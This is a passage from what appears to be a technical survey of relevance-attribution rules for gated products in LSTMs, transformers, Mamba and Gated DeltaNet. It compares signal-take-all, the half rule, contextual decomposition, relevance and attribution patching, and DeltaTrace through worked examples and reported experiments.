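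Poerner and colleagues advise against cell decomposition because it follows information only through the additive memory and misses the multiplicative route. Part of the same criticism applies to signal-take-all, which follows information through the candidates but ignores everything that acts through the gates.

Hao obtained less favourable results with signal-take-all on a two-layer LSTM language model. He used sentences built from fixed templates and counted how often the subject had the score with the largest absolute value. This happened in 65% of the simplest sentences, such as "The senators laugh", where choosing at random between the two words before the verb would succeed half the time. It happened in only 16% of sentences like "The officers that the parents hate laugh", where a clause with its own subject separates the main subject from its verb. The model predicted the correct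 verb form in all of the simplest sentences.

The words "The" and "the" often scored as highly as the nouns, although they do not indicate number. One possible reason, Hao suggests, is that the model uses a capitalised "The", which marks the start of a sentence, as a hint about which noun is the subject. He also found a correlation of −0.73 between the relevance scores of a noun and its determiner, so the two often partly cancelled out. Conservation allows this, because two large scores with opposite signs can have the same total as two small ones.

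Hao was mainly interested in the model itself. It predicted the verb better on templates where the subject more often had the largest score (a correlation of 0.65), which Hao takes as evidence that the model matches verbs with their subjects. But a low score for the subject could mean either that the model did not rely on the subject or that the subject's influence passed through a gate.

### The Moneybag counterexample

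The chapter in which Arras and colleagues defend signal-take-all for standard LSTMs also describes a case where it fails. In a simple game, an agent moves left or right along a line to collect coins, which count only if the agent has already picked up a Moneybag. The reward arrives at the end of the game. Arras and colleagues trained an LSTM to predict this reward from the sequence of events, then used LRP to find the events responsible.

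The task comes from research on delayed rewards. An agent that receives its reward only at the end of a sequence has difficulty learning which earlier actions earned it. In RUDDER, Arjona-Medina and colleagues address this by training a network to predict the total reward of a completed sequence, then redistributing that reward to the steps that contributed to it. They prove that redistribution does not change which strategies are best, although a poor division slows learning.

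Arras and colleagues used a simplified LSTM designed to make relevance easier to trace:

| Quantity | Equation |
|---|---|
| candidate | z(t) = α · sigm(Wz x(t) + bz) |
| input gate | i(t) = sigm(Ui y(t−1) + bi) |
| memory | c(t) = c(t−1) + i(t) ⊙ z(t) |
| output | y(t) = β · tanh(c(t)) |

Here α and β are positive constants. The network has no forget gate, so old contributions do not fade, and no output gate, so it cannot withhold a contribution and output it later. The candidate is always positive, so contributions to the memory cannot cancel each other out. The candidate depends only on the current event, while the input gate depends only on earlier outputs. Negative biases keep small, meaningless additions from accumulating in the memory. The researchers expect that such a network may need more memory cells than a standard LSTM to solve the same problem.

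The trained network stored the Moneybag event in its memory and used it to open the input gate of a coin counter. The Moneybag therefore affected the coin count only through a gate. Signal-take-all gave it no relevance, while the half and proportional rules gave relevance to both the Moneybag and the moves that led to it. Those two rules lost a small amount of relevance, mainly through the input gate at the first step.

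Suppose, to simplify, that the gate is 0 until the agent has the Moneybag and 1 afterward. The agent gets the Moneybag and then collects three coins, for a reward of 3.

| Event | Signal-take-all | Half rule | Loss in reward if the event had not happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moneybag | 0 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Each of the three coins | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Total | 3 | 3 | 6 |

The last column adds up to twice the reward, for the same reason that the gradient double-counts a product. The half rule's scores are also the Shapley values of the four events. Each coin earns its point only with the Moneybag, so the Shapley value splits that point equally between the two.

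The simplified LSTM also undermines the usual argument for signal-take-all. Its candidate is a scaled sigmoid that never reaches zero, so there is no zero point for the deep Taylor argument to use. The candidate also depends only on the current event, so earlier events can affect its contribution only through the gate. Removing the previous output from the candidate made relevance simpler to trace, but it also removed the only connection through which signal-take-all could have credited the Moneybag.

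The Moneybag result comes from individual sequences, not a measurement over many networks, but it shows that signal-take-all can miss an event on which the whole reward depends.

### Whether gates carry information

The original argument for signal-take-all is that gates are meant to control the flow of information without carrying information themselves. Training does not enforce this intention. The network computes its gates from the input, so their values can carry information about the input as easily as any other part of the network.

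In an extreme case, the signal could be constant and only the gate could vary with the input. Suppose a large bias always keeps a candidate close to 1, while its input gate is 0.2 for some words and 0.7 for others. The product written to memory is then close to the gate's value. Signal-take-all assigns the relevance to the candidate, where the bias absorbs nearly all of it, so the words that determined the gate receive almost none.

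Trained networks seem to fall between this extreme and the designers' intention. In the one-cell arithmetic networks, the signals did carry the numbers. But Levy and colleagues found that LSTMs use context mostly through their gates, and Arras and colleagues found that neither signal-take-all nor the half rule was better for every family of language models they tested.

How to divide the credit also depends on the purpose of the explanation. It is reasonable to take the open gate as given and assign one point to each coin if the aim is to find out what the coin counter counted. But if the aim is to teach an agent which actions earned the reward, the Moneybag needs credit, so signal-take-all is the wrong choice even though its scores add up correctly.

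RUDDER can avoid dividing products. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prefer to train the network to predict the final reward at every step and to credit each event with the change in the prediction. If the prediction rises from 1 to 3 when the agent picks up the Moneybag, the Moneybag receives a credit of 2, whether its effect passes through a gate or a signal. This method requires intermediate predictions, which an ordinary classifier does not make, and the scores depend on the quality of those predictions.

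## Expanding gated products into separate and joint effects

Contextual decomposition, Murdoch and colleagues' method for explaining an LSTM's predictions, splits a product according to where each factor's value came from, rather than between its gate and its signal. The user chooses a phrase, and the method writes every quantity in the network as a sum of two parts, one from the phrase and one from everything else. Multiplying two such sums gives several terms, and the terms that mix the phrase with its context are the interactions between them.

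Suppose the phrase contributes 0.3 to a gate and its context contributes 0.5, while the phrase adds 0.4 to the signal and the context subtracts 0.2. The product is (0.3 + 0.5) · (0.4 − 0.2) = 0.8 · 0.2 = 0.16, and multiplying out the sums gives four terms.

| | Signal from phrase (0.4) | Signal from context (−0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Gate from phrase (0.3) | 0.12 | −0.06 |
| Gate from context (0.5) | 0.20 | −0.10 |

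Contextual decomposition credits the phrase with 0.12, the only term that involves nothing else. The other three terms add up to 0.04.

Scored as its own phrase, the context gets −0.10. The two separate scores add up to 0.02, but the phrase and context together produce 0.16. The difference of 0.14 is their joint effect, the sum of the two mixed terms. REAT's phrase scores don't include joint effects.

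### Making sigmoid and tanh additive

The expansion requires each factor to be a sum, but an LSTM's gate is the sigmoid of a sum and its candidate is the tanh of one. Murdoch and colleagues make these functions additive by averaging over orderings, which gives each part of the total its Shapley share of the function's value. For two parts u and v, the share of u is

½[tanh(u) − tanh(0)] + ½[tanh(u + v) − tanh(v)].

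For tanh(2 − 1), the parts are 2 and −1.

| Part | Change if added first | Change if added second | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.964 | 1.523 | 1.244 |
| −1 | −0.762 | −0.202 | −0.482 |
| Total | | | 0.762 |

The shares add up to exactly tanh(1), although the first is larger than any value tanh can take. A sigmoid is 0.5 when its total is zero, so the changes add up to the gate's value minus 0.5. The remaining 0.5 must be assigned to some part, and the bias is the natural choice.

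### Which terms belong to the phrase

At each step, contextual decomposition writes the LSTM's output as β(t) + γ(t), where β(t) comes from the phrase and γ(t) is everything else. It splits the memory the same way. The current word counts towards the phrase if the phrase contains it, and towards the context otherwise. Biases belong to neither, so the input gate and the candidate each have three parts, and their product has nine terms.

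| | Candidate: phrase | Candidate: context | Candidate: bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate: phrase | β | γ | β |
| Gate: context | γ | γ | γ |
| Gate: bias | β | γ | γ |

The forget gate also has three parts and the old memory has two, so their product adds six more terms. Two of these go to β. One is the old memory's phrase part times the gate's phrase part, and the other is the old memory's phrase part times the gate's bias part. In total, five of the 15 terms go to β and ten go to γ.

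The method repeats the expansion at the next step with the new β and γ. At the end, it splits tanh of the memory by averaging over orderings and multiplies both parts by the whole output gate. The phrase's score is the class weights multiplied by the final β. This score is on the same scale as the LSTM's class score, so one can read it like a logistic regression coefficient.

In the simplified Moneybag game, the Moneybag opens a gate and the coins provide the signal, so every point comes from a mixed term. Contextual decomposition would give the Moneybag and each coin a score of 0 separately, but a score of 3 to the Moneybag and all three coins together. Signal-take-all and the half rule each return four separate numbers, so neither can show that the reward depends on a combination. Contextual decomposition can, but only if the user thinks to score the right combination.

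Assigning every mixed term to γ can also make an early phrase fade from the explanation faster than from the network's memory. Suppose the forget gate is 0.9 at each step after the phrase, with 0.6 from its bias and 0.3 from the later words. After ten steps, the memory keeps about 35% of the phrase's contribution, but β keeps only about 0.6%, because it is multiplied by 0.6 at each step. The rest of the 35% moves to γ because the later words contributed to the gate's value.

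### Tests on sentiment

Murdoch and colleagues tested the method on LSTMs that classified film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank and Yelp reviews as positive or negative. They judged its word scores against the coefficients of a logistic regression, which was nearly as accurate as the LSTM on the film reviews (83.2% versus 87.2%).

They also looked for film reviews with a long passage whose sentiment was opposite to that of the whole review, such as praise for an actress followed by a complaint about her choice of films. These passages made up between one third and two thirds of the review, and the dataset includes human sentiment labels for them. A good method should give positive passages higher scores than negative ones. The last column below measures this with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions of scores. It is 1 if the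 two groups do not overlap and 0 if there is no separation in the right direction.

| Method | Correlation, film reviews | Correlation, Yelp | Separation of opposed passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual decomposition | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Occlusion | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| Cell decomposition | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.61 |

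Contextual decomposition did best in two columns, but on Yelp the simpler cell decomposition had a slightly higher correlation. Contextual decomposition has a clearer advantage on passages, where integrated gradients gave negative scores to 87% of the positive ones and cell decomposition tended to score negative passages higher than positive ones.

Arras and colleagues object to these benchmarks. A logistic regression on single words ignores word order and context, which an LSTM can use, and the human labels for phrases ignore the rest of the sentence. The passage test therefore favors methods that score a passage by its meaning alone, which is how contextual decomposition defines β. In "used to be my favorite", the word "favorite" is positive by itself but may well make the phrase more negative, since losing a favorite is worse than losing something ordinary. A method that gives the word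 a negative score could be correctly measuring its effect in the phrase.

The negation test examines the joint effects. Murdoch and colleagues searched the film reviews for short negated phrases, then subtracted the scores of the negating word and the negated words from the score of the whole phrase. The result should be positive for "isn't a bad film" and negative for "isn't very interesting". Contextual decomposition clearly separated the two kinds of negation and placed them towards the extremes of the interaction scores for all short phrases. Occlusion, the only other method compared that can produce such scores, gave the two kinds overlapping scores around zero. Murdoch and colleagues conclude that the LSTM had learned a mechanism for negation. The phrases came from the training set, so the test does not show how well this mechanism works on new reviews.

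### How separate the separate effects are

Murdoch and colleagues define β as the phrase's contribution alone, but β still depends on the context. In the tanh example, the phrase contributes 2 to the total, but its share changes with the other terms.

| Contribution of the context | Share of the phrase |
|---|---|
| −1 | 1.244 |
| 0 | 0.964 |
| 1 | 0.599 |

The phrase is the same in every row, but its "separate" effect is more than twice as large in the first row as in the last, because averaging over orderings splits the interaction inside tanh between the phrase and its context. The rule for gated products instead assigns all interactions to γ. Always adding the phrase first would do the same for the interaction inside tanh, giving the phrase a separate effect of 0.964 in every row. The parts sum to the total under either convention.

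Context can also affect a phrase's score through the output gate, which is not divided. If words after the phrase reduce this gate from 0.8 to 0.1, the phrase's final score falls to an eighth of what it was. Murdoch and colleagues report that they could divide this gate like the others, but that doing so did not improve the results.

They also put the bias first in every ordering because this improved the results. This choice can change the shares considerably. If a tanh unit has a bias of 1 and the phrase adds 2, the phrase's share is 0.23 with the bias first and 0.60 when averaged over both orders. A larger bias share in the forget gate also keeps more of the phrase in β at later steps, which may be why the scores improved. But choosing the rules by how sensible the scores look makes sensible scores weaker evidence that the rules describe the network.

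### Failure on subtraction

On the one-cell arithmetic networks described earlier, contextual decomposition passed the addition test with correlations above 99.99% for both numbers. On subtraction, the correlations should have been close to 100% and −100%, but they averaged −26% and −50% and varied widely among the 50 networks. Only about half of the relevance went to the two numbers that mattered. The mean squared difference between the sum of the two numbers' scores and the network's answer was about 0.05, similar to the 0.04 that would result from giving both numbers a score of zero.

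Arras and colleagues suggest that saturated gates may be the cause. For example, suppose two parts each add 5 to a sigmoid gate's total input. The gate is almost fully open, and removing either part would leave it at 0.993. Averaging over orderings still gives each part a share of 0.25, and the expansion multiplies these shares by the signal as if each part had opened a quarter of the gate.

The treatment of mixed terms may also contribute. Unlike addition, keeping track of which number came first requires terms that combine the second number with the memory of the first. These terms go to γ, whichever of the two numbers the user chooses as the phrase.

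The method can still be useful for text despite this failure. When Arras and colleagues deleted the most relevant words from film reviews, contextual decomposition scored 92 on a scale where occlusion scores 100, close to signal-take-all's 97. For the least relevant words, it scored 36 to signal-take-all's 49. In a later chapter, they argue that a method that fails on an LSTM with a single memory cell is generally less suitable. That concern is reasonable when word order matters, but sentiment can often be judged fairly well from the words alone.

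### Choosing which interactions to count

In *Analysing Neural Language Models*, Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019) propose generalised contextual decomposition, which lets the user choose which terms go to β. Their motivating case is verb agreement. In "The boys near the car greet", the verb's form depends on "boys", but the words in between determine when the network should use that information. Those words act on the memory of "boys" through the gates, and the original method assigns the resulting terms to γ.

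Their main setting therefore also gives β the terms in which a context part of the gate multiplies a phrase part of the signal. In the opening example, this adds 0.20 to the phrase's 0.12, for a total of 0.32. Signal-take-all gives the same result, because the whole gate times the phrase's part of the signal is 0.8 · 0.4. The two also share a limitation here, since the −0.06 that the phrase contributes by letting through the context's signal still goes to γ. Jumelet and colleagues, who credit the idea to earlier work by Arras and colleagues, also divide the output gate and average over all orderings instead of putting the bias first.

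Jumelet and colleagues applied the method to a two-layer LSTM language model trained on Wikipedia, to test whether selected parts of its computation were enough to produce the right verb form. For plural subjects followed by a singular noun, the full model was right in 92% of cases, and the part due to the subject alone was right in 100%. For singular subjects followed by another singular noun, using only the subject's part lowered accuracy from 99.2% to 93.0%. The part due to the biases favored the singular almost every time, so its accuracy was 99.8% for these singular subjects and 0% for the plural ones. They conclude that the model predicts the singular by default and predicts a plural only with evidence from the subject. In the training text, the plural forms of the test verbs were over five times as common as the singular forms, so frequency does not explain the default.

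These results also show how much the treatment of biases matters. The next table gives the accuracy of the subject's part after the researchers removed every term involving a bias.

| Sentences | Bias first | All orderings |
|---|---|---|
| Simple, singular subject | 7.7% | 69.7% |
| Simple, plural subject | 65.7% | 100% |
| Singular subject, then singular noun | 14.8% | 72.7% |
| Plural subject, then singular noun | 82.7% | 100% |

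In both columns, plural subjects depend less on the biases than singular ones, so the main conclusion holds. But the size of the effect depends heavily on a choice unrelated to the network. Jumelet and colleagues noticed the impact of this choice only after reviewers read their paper, and they published both sets of results. They describe the link between plural subjects and verbs as causal, which is a stronger claim than the method supports, because it discards terms from a decomposition rather than changing the model's input or activations and running it again.

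### Building a hierarchy of phrases

Contextual decomposition needs a separate run for each phrase, and a 40-word review contains 820 phrases of consecutive words. *Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions* (Singh, Murdoch and Yu, 2018) introduces agglomerative contextual decomposition, which automates the choice of phrases. It scores every word, selects those with scores close to the highest, and tries extending each one by a neighbouring word. It ranks the extended phrases by how much the extra word changes the score, then repeats these steps until it has covered the whole text. The resulting tree might show that "very" makes "good" more positive and that "not" then reverses "very good".

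Singh and colleagues call this change in score an interaction, but it also includes the new word's separate effect. In the opening example, adding the context to the phrase raises the score from 0.12 to 0.16. This change of 0.04 is the sum of a separate effect of −0.10 and a joint effect of 0.14. The procedure could therefore miss a strong interaction if the new word's separate effect cancels it.

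In one film review, the tree correctly marked "a great ensemble cast" as positive and a longer phrase about failing to rise above the ordinary as negative. The LSTM's mistake appeared only where the two phrases joined and the score became positive.

Singh and colleagues also asked eleven graduate students to use explanations to identify the more accurate of two models, one of which had some weights scrambled. For the sentiment LSTMs, the students did better than chance only with the hierarchy or with plain contextual decomposition, and the difference between these two was not statistically significant. They ranked the hierarchy highest for helping them trust the LSTM, but an explanation can inspire trust without being accurate.

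*Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods*, a 2022 survey, contrasts this bottom-up procedure with HEDGE, a later method from 2020 that builds such trees from the top down by dividing the whole text into smaller parts.

### Contextual decomposition for transformers

*Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (Hsu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to attention by splitting the queries, keys and values into β and γ parts. Multiplying the β parts of the queries and keys gives the β part of the attention scores, and applying softmax to these scores alone gives the β part of the attention weights. These weights multiply the β part of the values, and everything left over goes to γ.

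Hsu and colleagues describe their equations as free of approximations. β and γ do always add up to the model's real activations, but how the activations are split between them again depends on a convention. Suppose attention gives two positions weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and the component of interest affects only the first position's value, to which it adds 1. The component contributes nothing to the attention scores, so the β parts of both scores are zero. Softmax turns two zeros into two weights of 0.5, so β receives 0.5. With the attention weights frozen, the component would receive 0.9.

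Besides scoring input words, the method can find circuits, which are small sets of a model's components that perform a particular task. For this use, β starts as the difference between an attention head's output and its average output, and the method follows this difference forward through the model. It then ranks heads by the size of β relative to γ in the components they affect.

They tested this on three tasks for which other researchers had already identified circuits by hand, such as working out which person in a sentence receives an object. The ranking agreed closely with those circuits. The average area under the ROC curve was 97%, meaning that a head from the hand-identified circuit would outrank a head from outside it about 97% of the time. The method took seconds, while ACDC, which tests components by replacing their activations, often took hours. It also needed fewer heads than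 EAP, a faster gradient-based approximation of ACDC's tests, to match the full model's performance. The hand-identified circuits still performed better than either method's circuits of the same size.

These results support the method as a fast way to find important heads, but a ranking can be right even if the individual shares are wrong. The measure also ignores the sign of a head's contribution, and the procedure has some settings to tune, such as the number of heads selected in each round. Hsu and colleagues looked only for attention heads, leaving circuits with feed-forward layers to future work. Their equations do not cover SwiGLU's product, so extending the method to SwiGLU would require choosing how to split Swish and where to put the mixed terms.

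## Testing product rules on gated language models and state-space models

Activation patching directly tests attribution scores. Researchers run a model on one text, replace an internal activation with its value from a second text, and measure how much the output changes. For example, the first text might be "After Mary and John went to the shop, Mary gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "John". The second text swaps the two names. Replacing one attention head's output with its value from the second text shows how much that head helps the model choose "John" over "Mary".

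Each replacement requires its own run, and a large model has thousands of heads and layers and hundreds of thousands of neurons. Neel Nanda's attribution patching estimates all the effects at once with

estimated change = (new activation − old activation) · (gradient at the old activation).

This takes one run on each text and one backward pass. It applies the tangent map inside the network, so it is accurate for small changes and less accurate the more the function curves.

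*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces the gradient in this formula with a coefficient from LRP, an activation's relevance divided by its value. This method, called relevance patching, takes the same amount of compute as attribution patching, because the software only has to detach some factors before the backward pass. It freezes the same factors as Golden in normalisation, attention and activation functions, but in a gated feed-forward layer it uses the half rule, whereas Golden froze the gate.

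### Why SwiGLU gets the half rule

One unit of a SwiGLU layer outputs Swish(g) · s, where g is the gate's weighted sum of its inputs and s is the signal. The half rule follows in four steps.

1. Swish(g) is g · sigm(g). Freezing the sigmoid at its current value, c, turns the output into c · g · s.
2. Both g and s are linear in the layer's input, so the output is now a constant times a product of two linear terms.
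3. As with any such product, gradient times input counts the output twice, because g and s each receive cgs.
4. Detaching half of the product halves both slopes, so the scores add up to the output.

At g = 4 and s = 3, the output is 11.78 and each factor receives a score of 5.89. Averaging the two frozen maps in the earlier SwiGLU example gives the same scores.

This argument is about making scores add up to the output, but patching measures a change in the output. Estimating that change can require different slopes. The next table compares the true change in this unit's output with estimates from three sets of slopes.

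| Patch | True change | Gradient | Half rule | Signal-take-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce both g and s by 10% | −2.32 | −2.44 | −1.18 | −1.18 |
| Set s to 0 | −11.78 | −11.78 | −5.89 | −11.78 |
| Set g to 0 | −11.78 | −12.63 | −5.89 | 0 |
| Set both to 0 | −11.78 | −24.42 | −11.78 | −11.78 |

The gradient is best in the first three rows and worst in the last, where it counts the product twice. The half rule is exact when the patch removes both factors, but it gives half the true effect when the patch removes only one. Conservation therefore doesn't guarantee that a rule predicts patching well.

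### Agreement with real patching

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested relevance patching on 100 pairs of sentences like the one about Mary and John. In eight language models, they compared its estimates with real patching for the outputs of attention and feed-forward layers and for the residual stream, the running sum to which every layer adds its output. Relevance patching generally agreed better with real patching than attribution patching did, with larger gains for feed-forward outputs and the residual stream than for attention outputs.

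The most striking result was for the feed-forward outputs of GPT-2 Large, where the correlation with real patching rose from 0.006 to 0.956. But GPT-2 has no gated feed-forward layers, so this improvement must come from changes other than the half rule, such as freezing the divisor in normalisation. Nanda had already identified normalisation as a source of error in the residual stream.

Three of the eight models, two from the Qwen2 family and one from Gemma 2, have gated feed-forward layers. Relevance patching also did better on these, but it changed the treatment of normalisation, attention, activation functions and gates together, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the half rule. Correlation is also unaffected by a common scale factor, so it would still be 1 if a method's estimates were all exactly half the true effects.

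In 2025, Arras and colleagues compared versions of LRP with ALTI-Logit, another decomposition method, which follows each token's contribution through the layers to the model's prediction. They used a different test on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3, in which the correct answer was the word that determines a verb's form. Neither product rule was better for every model family. Only Llama 3 has gated feed-forward layers, so in the other two the choice of rule matters mainly for the products inside attention. The test measures whether a method finds the right word, but not whether its scores predict the size of a change.

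### Circuits found with relevance patching

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, applied relevance patching to five models with gated feed-forward layers from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. They compared it with EAP-IG, a form of attribution patching that averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they kept the 10% of components with the highest scores. The task's circuit consisted of the components kept for at least half of the examples.

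They measured each circuit's reuse and specificity gap. Reuse is the share of an example's components that belong to the task's circuit. The specificity gap is how many more percentage points a task's accuracy falls when they remove its own circuit than when they remove another task's.

| | Heads and layers, relevance patching | Heads and layers, EAP-IG | Neurons, relevance patching | Neurons, EAP-IG |
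|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 78.4% | 88.6% | 4.5% | 3.9% |
| Specificity gap | 5.4 | 0.7 | 26.8 | 29.4 |

Overall, with both methods, circuits made of whole heads and feed-forward layers are consistent within a task but mostly not specific to it, while circuits made of neurons are specific to the task but vary from one example to the next. Removing a circuit usually reduced accuracy more than removing a random set of the same size, with exceptions such as the logic task.

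The two methods often selected different components for their circuits. Their scores for the same example had an average rank correlation of only 0.36. Of the heads and layers in either method's circuit for a task, only 23% were in both. Two EAP-IG circuits for different tasks overlapped more, at 56%. So a circuit can pass a removal test even when another method with similar results selects mostly different components.

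These tests don't show which method treats gates correctly. In this study, a neuron is one entry of the vector that enters the feed-forward layer's last matrix. In a gated layer, that entry is the product of a gate and a signal, so setting the neuron to zero removes the whole product, no matter how a method divides credit between the gate and the signal.

### Correcting the gradient with second derivatives

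Another option is to keep the ordinary gradient and estimate its error. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the true effect of a patch as

(gradient · δ) + ½ δ′Hδ + remainder,

where δ is the change in the activation and H is the Hessian of the output with respect to that activation. Attribution patching keeps only the first term. Their correction adds the second, which a further backward pass can compute without building the whole matrix H. A corrected estimate costs about three times as much as an uncorrected one.

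For the product x₁x₂, this correction is exact. Moving from (4, 3) to (0, 0) changes the product by −12. The gradient estimate is −24, and the second-order term adds 12. The correction removes the double counting without a rule for dividing credit. For the SwiGLU unit in the last row of the table above, it changes the estimate from −24.42 to −12.57, compared with a true change of −11.78. The remaining error comes from the curvature of Swish. Stacked products have higher degrees, so this correction is not exact for them either.

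Zhang and Wang conclude that most of the error in attribution patching comes from how the rest of the network responds to the patch, not from curvature at the patched component. The whole network's curvature was 2 to 66 times the component's, and the two had almost no correlation (0.04). Correcting the estimates with the component's curvature alone produced errors above 750%.

The paper does not separately measure the contributions of softmax, normalisation, activation functions and gated products in the rest of the network, but its results allow an indirect comparison of models with and without gated feed-forward layers. The next table shows errors for attention heads on sentences like the one about Mary and John. Each figure is the average error for the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

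| Model | Gated feed-forward layers | Attribution patching | One correction | Five smaller steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | no | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Pythia 410M | no | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | yes | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | yes | 16.5 | 9.1 | 6.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | yes | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |

The gated models did not have larger errors than the others, so feed-forward gates are not obviously the main problem. But the models also differ in size and training, and all of them have products in their attention layers. Recomputing the second-order term with the feed-forward gates detached would show how much of it depends on them.

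In Pythia, a single correction made the estimates much worse because the patches were too large for a quadratic approximation. Splitting each patch into five steps and applying the correction at every step fixed this. The method helped less on factual questions, where five steps reduced Llama's error only from 53.2% to 48.7%.

The size of the second-order term also helps identify unreliable estimates. Zhang and Wang divide this term by the first-order estimate and correct only the components with a high ratio. On GPT-2, this gave 97% of the improvement from correcting every component, with 28% of the computation. One attention head that detects repeated words had a true effect of 0.765, but attribution patching estimated 0.174 and ranked it 27th. The correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th, closer to its true rank of 7th. The study did not compare these corrections with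 relevance patching, so it is unclear which is more accurate for gated models.

### Two kinds of product in Mamba

State-space models carry a hidden state from one step to the next and update it linearly. In Mamba, a widely used recent version, the model computes the coefficients of this update from the current input:

h(t) = A(t) h(t−1) + B(t) x(t)

y(t) = C(t) h(t)

Here A(t) controls how much of the old state the model keeps, B(t) controls what it writes to the state, and C(t) controls what it reads from it. These coefficients let the model keep some tokens and discard others. Each Mamba block then multiplies the result by a second gate, the Swish of a linear function of the block's input.

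*MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) uses different rules for these two kinds of product. It freezes A, B and C at their current values, which makes the state a fixed weighted sum of the inputs, much like an LSTM's memory with frozen gates. For the second gate, it freezes the sigmoid inside Swish and applies the half rule, as in SwiGLU.

Freezing one factor of the second product would also conserve relevance, so conservation alone does not explain why the rules differ. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues argue that halving stays closer to the direction of the gradient, and halving worked better than freezing one factor in their experiments.

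The half rule is also easier to use with Swish than with the gates of an LSTM, where relevance can become very large as it passes back through a sigmoid. Freezing the sigmoid in Swish prevents this by making Swish(g) a constant times g. This difference could help explain why the half rule did well on Mamba but no better than chance in the LSTM sentiment test. Mamba's A(t) would have the same problem as a sigmoid gate, because the model computes it with an exponential, which is never zero.

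The researchers tested their method on an image model and on Mamba language models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, using film reviews, tweets labelled by emotion, short biographies and pairs of sentences for the language models. They compared the method with gradient times input, two methods that average gradients, a simpler form of LRP and two methods that treat Mamba's state updates as attention. They report that their method outperformed these baselines by a wide margin. Its scores also added up to nearly the model's output, with most of the difference due to biases, while the scores from gradient times input were often far off.

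Freezing A(t) has the same drawback as freezing an LSTM's forget gate, because a word then gets no credit for making the model forget earlier text.

### DeltaTrace and exact differences between two runs

The rules so far use activations from only one run. *DELTATRACE* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses two runs, one with the original prompt and one in which an end-of-sequence token replaces every prompt token to be explained. It keeps the model's response fixed, measures how much the response's log-probability differs between the two runs, and divides this difference exactly among the replaced tokens.

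DeltaTrace works backwards like an ordinary gradient calculation, but replaces each tangent slope with the slope of the straight line between the masked and original runs. In the earlier example, sigm(a)·b rose from 1 to 2.95. If these are the outputs of the masked and original runs, DeltaTrace accounts for the full rise of 1.95, while the gradient at the original input, multiplied by the changes in a and b, accounts for only 1.19.

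For a product of a gate g and a signal s, its rule is

Δ(gs) = (mean of s) · Δg + (mean of g) · Δs,

where each mean is over the two runs. These are the Shapley shares from earlier, with the masked run as the baseline. DeltaTrace uses this rule for SwiGLU, and also for attention, so a change in the attention weights receives credit instead of being frozen.

The formula also shows when the half rule is suitable for explaining a difference between two texts. The half rule multiplies a change in the signal by half the gate's current value, while DeltaTrace multiplies it by the gate's mean value over the two runs. The rules agree if the gate is zero in the other run. If the gate is the same in both runs, DeltaTrace multiplies by the gate's full value, twice what the half rule uses. When the texts differ in only a few words, many gates will change little, so the half rule will tend to underestimate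 the effect of their signals.

Liang and colleagues also derived rules for Gated DeltaNet, a layer that replaces attention with a recurrent memory. The memory is a matrix S that stores values under keys. At each step, a retention gate α scales the old memory. The layer looks up the current key in the scaled memory, subtracts the result from the new value, and multiplies the difference by a write gate β. It then adds this correction to the memory under the same key and uses a query to read the updated memory.

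Every one of these operations can involve factors that differ between the two runs. For the retention gate, the rule is

Δ(αS) = α₁ΔS + S₀Δα,

where 1 marks the original run and 0 the masked run. Suppose α rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and one entry of S rises from 2 to 3. The product rises by 1.7, from 1 to 2.7. The formula gives 0.9 to the memory and 0.8 to the gate. Exchanging the roles of the two runs gives 0.5 to the memory and 1.2 to the gate, which is equally exact. DeltaTrace calculates both versions for the whole layer and averages them, giving 0.7 and 1.0.

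With more than two factors, this average need not be the Shapley value. After two steps, part of the memory is the starting memory multiplied by two retention gates. If all three factors are 0 in the masked run and 1 in the original, one version gives all the credit to the starting memory and the other gives it all to the second gate. Their average gives the first gate no credit, although the product would be zero if that gate stayed at 0. This example is extreme, since real gates rarely go from exactly 0 to exactly 1, but it shows that credits can add up to the exact total and still be divided in different ways.

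Liang and colleagues tested DeltaTrace on 13 retrieval and reasoning tasks with 1,243 examples. In one test, they masked the highest-scoring tokens first and measured how quickly the probability of the response fell. They reported this as a deletion score, where lower means a faster fall. On Qwen3-8B, which uses ordinary attention, DeltaTrace had the lowest deletion score of seven methods on 10 of the 13 tasks. Its deletion score was lower than that of AttnLRP, a form of LRP for transformers, on 12.

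Qwen3.5-9B combines attention with Gated DeltaNet layers. On this model, DeltaTrace was compared only with FlashTrace, which traces a response back to its sources in several rounds. The second measure below is how often each method found the evidence that the answer depended on. For HotpotQA, whose questions combine several facts, a method had to find every relevant fact.

| Task | Deletion score, FlashTrace | Deletion score, DeltaTrace | Evidence found, FlashTrace | Evidence found, DeltaTrace |
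|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up two keys | 0.098 | 0.100 | 52.9% | 71.9% |
| Look up eight keys | 0.370 | 0.403 | 10.7% | 14.6% |
| Find eight values of one key | 0.251 | 0.221 | 22.3% | 26.4% |
| HotpotQA | 0.215 | 0.147 | 58.3% | 95.8% |

DeltaTrace found more evidence on all 11 tasks where evidence was measured and had lower deletion scores on 9 of 13. The deletion test favors DeltaTrace somewhat because it masks tokens with the same end-of-sequence token that DeltaTrace uses for its second run. The evidence measure doesn't depend on this choice of token in the same way. Both tests compare complete methods, so they don't show how much the gate rules contributed.

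### What an intervention can settle

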